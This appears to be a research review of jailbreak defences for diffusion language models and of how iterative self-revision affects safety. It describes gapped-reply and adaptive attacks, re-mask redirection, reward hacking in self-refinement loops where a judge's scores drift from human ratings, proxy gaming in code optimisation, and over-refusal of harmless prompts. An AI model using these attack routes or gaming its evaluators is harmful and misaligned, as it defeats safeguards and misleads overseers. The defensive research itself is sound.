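A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to their original values. Taking the highest total lets the refusal appear wherever it fits best in the window. If the model starts to comply anyway, the end-of-text token is meant to end the reply before it gives much help.

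Xie and colleagues trained LLaDA on 3,000 harmful questions, which took about 12 minutes on two GPUs. For comparison, they trained another version with the same reward applied to the start of the reply. Averaged over eight kinds of adversarial prompt and scored by the paper's own judge, the attack success rates were:

| Training | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 73% | 74% |
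| Refusal at the start | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal in the middle | 7% | 8% |

The two trained versions differed only in where the refusal went, so this is good evidence that position matters in training. It doesn't show that the middle is more important in general. LLaDA already refused at the start of its replies, so more training there may have added less than training at a position neglected in its earlier safety data.

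Some of the improvement may come from incoherent text rather than refusal. Xie and colleagues report that when a reply starts to comply and a refusal then appears in the middle, the rest often becomes incoherent. Their judges require specific and convincing harmful content, so such replies count as safe. Scores on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 69.8% to 68.3% on school mathematics and from 32.8% to 30.4% on programming. The method did worst on prompts that hide a harmful request in a story or metaphor, where attack success was about 14% on both test sets.

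The experiments did not cover gapped replies or over-refusal. The coverage account predicts only a modest benefit on gapped replies, because the model is rewarded for refusing in the middle but isn't trained to stop when harmful text surrounds a gap. A gap might also lie outside the 40-token window or be too short for the refusal sentence. Over-refusal is a concern because all the training questions were harmful, so only the penalty discouraged the model from refusing harmless ones.

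### What A2D costs

A2D caused no false refusals on XSTest, but those prompts are short. Jeung and colleagues also used the 70 longest prompts from a set of harmless requests that look harmful. The shares that received a compliant answer were:

| Further training | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 55.7% | 45.7% | 14.3% |
| Refusal training | 25.7% | 28.6% | 4.3% |
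| Preference training | 44.3% | 20.0% | 12.9% |
| A2D | 47.1% | 54.3% | 12.9% |

A2D matched or beat the other two kinds of training on all three models, but LLaDA complied with six fewer long harmless prompts after A2D than before it. Dream complied with 9 of the 70 prompts after A2D and 10 before, so most of its over-refusal on them predates A2D. Dream's near-perfect score on direct harmful requests is less impressive because it also refuses most long harmless ones.

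None of these tests measures over-refusal during infilling. A writer might ask the model to complete a passage in a crime novel or a safety manual, where the surrounding text mentions dangerous things for good reasons. A2D could leave the gap empty, and a direct-request test would not reveal this. A2D's training includes safe replies with gaps, which should help, but a fair test would compare how the model handles gaps in harmless and harmful texts on the same topics.

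The effect on general ability was small. LLaDA's average score fell from 66.6% to 66.2% on general knowledge and from 41.4% to 40.6% on mathematics, while its programming score rose from 32.6% to 35.0%. Dream's mathematics score fell from 57.2% to 55.9%, whereas it fell to 46.9% after refusal training.

Jeung and colleagues also tested conditions that did not appear in training. On three other sets of harmful requests, attack success on gapped replies fell from between 77.3% and 92.3% to at most 1.3% for every model, though the gapped replies were of much the same kind as in the main comparison. Asking the model not to use the end-of-text token did not weaken the defence. That test used rewritten adversarial prompts rather than gapped replies, so it doesn't show whether the instruction would matter when a user supplies part of the reply.

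### Independent tests

*MaskForge* (2026) tested a rebuilt version of A2D. On Dream, it reduced attack success from 66% to 30% in one existing gapped-reply test and from 79% to 26% in another. This confirms that A2D helps, but the remaining rates are far above the zero reported in the original paper. In an adaptive test, attacks still succeeded 85% of the time. The rebuilt version may be weaker than the original, and the two papers used different judges, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much protection the original would have given.

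The classifier formula suggests why protection can fail when the inputs change. With A2D, the model ends the text only if it recognises harm in the context, and otherwise fills the gap as usual. Training on one set of harmful replies helps the model recognise similar ones, but can't ensure that it recognises every other kind.

A2D can also make a model more vulnerable to attack under a procedure that its training did not cover. In *Re-Mask and Redirect*, Singh (2026) found that attacks under one such procedure succeeded 89.9% of the time against the A2D version and 76.1% of the time against the untreated model. Singh attributes this to A2D's end-of-text tokens, which leave no written refusal in the context to counter later harmful text. These tokens let A2D refuse in a gap of any size, but they may be a weakness under other procedures.

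Researchers also disagree about how unsafe the released models are on gapped replies. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, ran the same test as Jeung and colleagues, and so did *MaskForge* and Wang and colleagues. For requests from JailbreakBench, they report the following attack success rates:

| Source | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
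| Jeung and colleagues | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | 85.5% | 35.8% |
| *MaskForge* | 70.0% | 79.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 8.0% | 5.0% |

Judging errors explain little of the difference, since two people who read the LLaDA replies behind Wang and colleagues' 8.0% put the rate at 14% and 12%. Reply length is also unlikely to be the main cause, because Lee and colleagues and Jeung and colleagues report nearly the same figure for LLaDA despite using 128 and 512 tokens respectively. The cause may be the decoding settings or how the software passed the gapped replies to the model. Until someone finds it, comparisons within one paper are more reliable than the absolute rates.

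Defences that change only the decoding procedure have helped less than A2D did in its original tests. Wang and colleagues use a rule that commits refusal words early, which reduced attack success on HarmBench replies with gaps from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% for Dream. Lee and colleagues shift the model's internal activations towards refusal when they detect harm, and redo suspicious passages. This lowered LLaDA's attack success rates on three test sets from 85.5–89.0% to 63.4–70.1%, but changed Dream's by two percentage points or less.

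Yusuf and colleagues instead push the model's predictions away from a collection of known unsafe texts. If $p$ is the ordinary prediction and $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is an average of those texts, weighted by how well each one matches the visible tokens, the new prediction is

$$p + \beta\,(p - p_{\text{unsafe}})$$

where $\beta$ grows as the partial reply looks more like the unsafe texts. The benefit levels off at about 500 to 1,000 texts. For gapped replies, the collection would play much the same role as coverage in training. A harmful passage that resembled the collection would get a strong push, while one unlike anything in it would get almost none.

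All of the A2D results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled masked diffusion to 100 billion. The smallest LLaDA2.0 model is safer as released than the original LLaDA. On one existing gapped-reply test, *MaskForge* measured attack success of 21% to 33% for the newer model across three sets of requests, compared with 70% to 83% for the original. *MaskForge*'s adaptive test still succeeded at least 77% of the time on the newer model, so low attack success on an established gapped-reply test may not carry over to unfamiliar gapped replies.

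## Iterative refinement

In ordinary masked decoding, a token stays fixed once it is committed. Some masked diffusion systems instead let the model revise committed tokens during generation. A second kind of refinement, which works with any model, prompts the model to improve its own finished answer, often several times. Either kind can remove a refusal that the model had already written, or replace harmful text with a refusal.

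### Reopening committed tokens

The first tokens a masked diffusion model commits are often its least reliable, because it has almost no text to base them on. He and colleagues, in the *MDPO* paper, propose running-confidence remasking so that later steps can correct them. It needs no training. At every step, the software records the probability of the token that the model predicts at each masked position. It then gives each position $i$, committed or not, the score

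$$m_i = 1 - \max_{s \le t}\, p_s(i)$$

where $p_s(i)$ is the probability recorded at step $s$ and $t$ is the current step. The positions with the highest scores become masks again, and the number of masks shrinks from step to step.

Suppose a reply has four tokens and the software keeps one more token at each step. In the first step, the model's most confident prediction is a refusal word as the first token, with probability 0.5. With that word visible, the model predicts the second token with probability 0.9 and the third with 0.7. The ordinary loop would now keep the first two tokens, whereas running-confidence remasking keeps the second and third and masks the first again.

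If the neighbouring words continue the refusal, the model will probably then write the refusing word again with more confidence, but if they belong to a compliant answer, it will probably choose a word that fits them. A complying word committed on a weak guess can be replaced by a refusing one in the same way, so the rule favours whichever response the model becomes confident about. The score also belongs to the position rather than the word. If the model once predicted a refusing word there with probability 0.6 and now predicts a complying one with probability 0.4, the complying word is ranked as though its probability were 0.6.

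He and colleagues tested the rule only on reasoning tasks, where it usually helped. With blocks of 128 tokens, it raised LLaDA's accuracy on MATH-500 from 20.0% to 25.4% at 64 steps and from 39.4% to 40.8% at 256. But it lowered the MDPO-trained model's accuracy on Countdown from 71.1% to 57.4% when the model decoded each reply as one block in 256 steps.

Lee and colleagues studied harmful tokens in LLaDA when committed tokens are never revised. They scored each committed token by how closely its internal activations matched a direction associated with harm. In successful attacks, 80% of the tokens that scored as risky when committed still did 32 steps later, and 72% did after 96 steps. In failed attacks, the figures were 64% and 60%. Because the tokens are fixed, changes in their scores reflect changes in how the model represents them as the surrounding text fills in. The signal often persists,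 but the measurements don't show that it spreads to other positions. It also persists for most risky tokens in failed attacks, so a few risky tokens don't determine whether an attack succeeds.

Their defence combines a correction at every step with one chance to start again:

1. The software measures how strongly the activations at committed positions point towards harm, and turns this into a strength between 0 and 1.
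2. It shifts the activations at masked positions towards refusal in proportion to that strength.
3. After the first block of 32 tokens, a small classifier estimates whether the text is unsafe.
4. If so, the software masks the whole block again, together with 80% of the prompt, and the model regenerates those positions.

Against attacks that add a fixed adversarial prefix, this defence cut LLaDA's attack success rate from 32.7–51.2% to at most 2.4%. It helped much less with gapped replies. In an ablation on JailbreakBench requests, leaving the prompt unchanged raised attack success from 63.4% to 82.0%, close to the rate with no defence. This suggests that revising the model's own words achieves little while the harmful text that influenced them remains in the context.

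On Dream, masking the whole prompt instead of 60% of it cut attack success from 77.9% to 26.5%. Some of that drop may not be due to refusals, because masking the whole prompt also removes the request the model would need in order to answer.

In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues tested DiffuGuard, Li and colleagues' method, which also reopens committed tokens. Averaged over three attacks on JailbreakBench requests, it lowered LLaDA's attack success rate from 41.4% to 33.5% but raised Dream's from 18.5% to 42.2%. Under the prefix attack, Dream's rate rose from 0% to 35.4%. Li and colleagues had found the method helpful on average. It also changes the decoding order, so reopening tokens may not be the only cause of the increase. Still, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that safety in current masked diffusion models relies on committed refusals staying in place.

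### A two-state example

Rewriting finished answers is easier to analyse, because every pass starts and ends with a complete text that a judge can call safe or unsafe. Suppose each pass turns a safe text unsafe with probability $c = 0.02$ and repairs an unsafe one with probability $r = 0.08$. If $u_n$ is the unsafe share after $n$ passes, then

$$u_{n+1} = (1-r)\,u_n + c\,(1-u_n)$$

The share stops changing when the two flows are equal, at $u^* = c/(c+r) = 0.2$. Subtracting $u^*$ from both sides gives

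$$u_n = u^* + (1-c-r)^n\,(u_0 - u^*)$$

so each pass removes a tenth of the remaining distance from 20%. The unsafe shares for three kinds of first draft are:

| Passes | All drafts safe | Half unsafe | All unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 47.0% | 92.0% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 37.7% | 67.2% |
| 20 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 29.7% |
| Long run | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The first draft's influence halves about every six or seven passes, and the final share depends only on the ratio of the repair rate to the rate of harmful changes. Quadrupling the first rate or cutting the second to a quarter would lower the final share to 5.9%.

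A pass makes things worse on average whenever the unsafe share is below $c/(c+r)$. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the same threshold in terms of $p$, the share that is good before the pass. For the pass to help, the correction rate $r$ must exceed the corruption rate $c$ multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. If 99% of a model's drafts are safe, the multiplier is 99, so even a pass that repaired every unsafe draft would do net damage if it spoiled more than about 1% of the safe ones.

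The effect appears in measurements of correctness. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models revise their answers once without new information. Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and Llama-3.1-70B on a reading test each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the 70B model. The 8B model's accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it started at 17.4%. The 70B model started at 89.3% and fell by 1.1 points.

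Several researchers have used this kind of model for repeated self-correction. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a formula of the same form for accuracy after $t$ rounds. *MarkovScale* (2026) treats right and wrong answers as the two states of a Markov chain, which it calls a deliberately coarse description. The main weakness of this kind of model is that it assumes the rates stay constant.

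In practice, revision often slows down. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly refined abstracts of machine learning papers and made most of its edits in the first few passes. If both rates in the example halved after every pass, the first draft would permanently affect the outcome. A set of texts that started out safe would end up 3.7% unsafe, while a set that started out half unsafe would end up 44% unsafe.

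*Contextual Drag* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy declined over successive refinements, while taking a majority vote over independent answers steadily improved it. The paper attributes the decline to wrong drafts in the context, which make the model more likely to repeat the same mistakes in its next attempt. This resembles exposure bias, except that the model conditions on an entire earlier answer.

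### Security flaws in revised code

The most direct evidence of safety drifting over many passes comes from computer code. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java samples in which scanning tools and expert reviewers had found no security flaws. GPT-4o revised each sample ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, with no human edits in between, producing 400 versions. The first versions averaged 2.1 flaws, and those from rounds eight to ten averaged 6.2.

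In one chain, the model was asked to make a memory function faster, and in the first round it removed the function's bounds checks. In later rounds it added unsafe memory reuse and then a custom memory pool with several more flaws.

Because every chain began with flawless code, the number of flaws could only stay the same or rise at first. This matches the "all safe" column in the two-state example, where even a good reviser makes things worse. The experiment also didn't compare AI revisions with human programmers making the same changes, so it can't separate the effect of AI revision from the ordinary risk of adding code.

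Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar experiment on 24 Python and Java programs. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, a scanner found more flaws than at the start in 43.7% of chains. In both studies, the result depended strongly on the instruction:

| Instruction | Flaws found, Shukla and colleagues | Chains that got worse, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 52.8% |
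| Make the code faster | 124 | 38.2% |
| Improve it, with no aim given | 67 | 44.5% |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 28.6% |

Each instruction should account for a quarter of the chains, so the percentages in the last column should average 43.7%. They average 41.0%, so they are best read as approximate.

Three other models did better on severe flaws. 10.5% of GPT-5-Nano's chains ended with more severe flaws than they started with, compared with 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. These rates exclude minor flaws, so they aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 43.7%. The average number of severe flaws per program rose by 0.13 for GPT-5-Nano and fell by 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3, so these two models fixed about as many severe flaws as they introduced.

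An insecure program is a different kind of failure from a harmful answer. A model can introduce a security flaw by mistake and still refuse harmful requests, so these rates are weak evidence of how often revision would undo a refusal.

### Revision that reduces harm

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) reported the opposite trend. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that people had written to draw out harmful answers. They then had the model revise each answer four times, each time criticising it against one of 16 written principles, picked at random, before rewriting it. A separate preference model, trained on human judgements, gave higher harmlessness scores after every revision and lower helpfulness scores.

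The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and the researchers found the benefit of later revisions less obvious when they read the texts. They also caution that high scores from the preference model are less reliable.

These drafts started out harmful, so revision had many responses to repair and few safe ones to spoil. The same rates of repairing and spoiling could therefore produce an improvement in *Constitutional AI* and a decline in a test that starts from safe drafts. The paper reports average scores, which don't reveal either rate. Reitich illustrates this problem with an earlier test in which GPT-4's score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after self-correction. The model could have repaired none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled 8 right ones, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17, or done anything in between.

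Anthropic used the revised answers as training data. More recent systems apply the same loop of critique and revision to the answer a user will see. *Reflect* (2026) has a model check its draft against a set of principles to catch rare but severe failures, and also keeps the results as training data. *Statutory AI* (2026) replaces general principles with relevant articles of law. It needs only one round of critique and revision because the first critique includes all the articles. Two automatic judges preferred its results to those of four rounds in the style of *Constitutional AI*.

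Revision may work better than recovery in the middle of a reply because a model that reviews a draft answers at the start of a new turn, where it learned to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* used the same cue, the start of a turn, to bring back refusals partway through harmful replies. However, refusal training rarely includes requests to polish a harmful draft, so the model may treat the task as editing. Under the coverage account, we would then expect a low repair rate, especially if the instruction asks for better style or more detail without mentioning harm.

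### The instruction

Zhang's experiment isolates the effect of the instruction by keeping the first answers fixed and varying the wording of the revision request. All five instructions lowered average accuracy across 11 models on the reading test. A neutral instruction lowered it least, and the instructions that pushed hardest for a different answer changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

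A procedure can also be so conservative that it has no effect. In one of Zhang's runs, OLMo-3-7B had to say whether to keep or change its answer, and the software kept the answer by default if the model gave no clear decision. The model got 533 of 1,319 mathematics problems right both before and after this step, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For a model whose drafts are almost always safe, this default would preserve refusals but leave the occasional harmful draft uncorrected.

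*Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that vague requests for improvement stopped helping or reduced quality after a few turns, while specific requests reliably changed the quality they named. This fits the code experiments, where asking for security led to the fewest flaws. But even in the security-focused rounds of Shukla and colleagues' experiment, only 27% left the code safer. Most of these were among the first three rounds, and later rounds more than cancelled the gains. The model often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own faulty versions.

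### The judge

Iterative refinement relies on an evaluator's feedback, and the text can improve by the evaluator's standard while getting worse by other standards. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He et al., 2024) studied this with college application essays. For five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 scored an essay and gave feedback, and another copy rewrote it. The first copy's scores rose well above those of human readers, whose ratings fell in the last round. A third copy, which scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, stayed close to the human ratings.

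The gap was large when the judge and the writer saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that the two copies come to misread the scoring guide in the same way because they read the same history. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. There were only 23 starting essays, so a real gap could have gone undetected where the result was not significant.

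Automatic tests have similar weaknesses. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, had agents optimize code against a proxy for performance. In 73.8% of runs on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the proxy score improved without any gain on the real task.

Chen and colleagues found a security version of this problem. Their software rejected every revision in which a scanner found a new severe flaw, so the scanner showed no decline in security. But a separate reviewer, Claude Opus 4.5, found that hidden security problems increased in 20.8% of chains with the scanner and 12.5% without it. In one case, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that checked user input, a change that no scanner rule covered.

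The percentages appear to be out of 96 chains, so the rise is about eight chains and could be due to chance. It is clearer that the scanner did not reduce hidden problems. A fuller system, which also listed the protective parts of the program and rejected any revision that removed them, lowered the rate to 2.1%.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and that a separately trained critic improves reasoning. For harmful replies, a shared blind spot is a kind of harm that the model doesn't recognise either when writing or when reviewing. Refinement could also remove a refusal if the judge scores only helpfulness, because refusing would then count as a defect.

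### Training for revision

Ordinary safety fine-tuning trains a model to write a first answer but not to revise one. Based on exposure bias, we would expect training the model to revise its own drafts to help, and there is some evidence for this outside safety.

He et al. found that LLaDA changed a right answer to a wrong one during refinement on about 10% of their training problems. Reinforcement learning on only these problems worked better in most settings than training on the full set, presumably because they give the model the most practice at keeping a right answer.

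*Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) trains a diffusion model to decide whether to keep a token or mask it again. The training examples come from running the model forward one step and using the mistakes it makes. Random mistakes would be easier to produce, but the model would then train on errors it never makes. This is also the argument for using DAgger instead of a fixed set of demonstrations.

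Models that handle text and images can learn to revise in a similar way. *From Stages to States* (2026) trains one such model on its own earlier reasoning and gives examples of the model correcting a mistake and then keeping the corrected answer. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens. According to *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), models trained for reasoning sometimes recheck a step even when nothing has visibly gone wrong, which standard models rarely do.

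A safety version of this training would need two kinds of examples. In the first, a harmful draft is followed by a refusal, which would raise the repair rate $r$. In the second, the draft is already a sound refusal and the model should return it unchanged, even when asked to improve it, which would lower $c$. The second kind matters more for a model that already refuses reliably, because nearly all of its drafts on harmful requests are refusals.

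Testing such a model would require judging each draft and its revision as a pair, and estimating the spoiling rate $c$ would take a large sample. If 300 safe drafts all stayed safe after one pass, a developer could be about 95% confident that $c$ was below 1%. At $c = 0.01$, ten passes with no repairs would still leave 9.6% of initially safe drafts unsafe.
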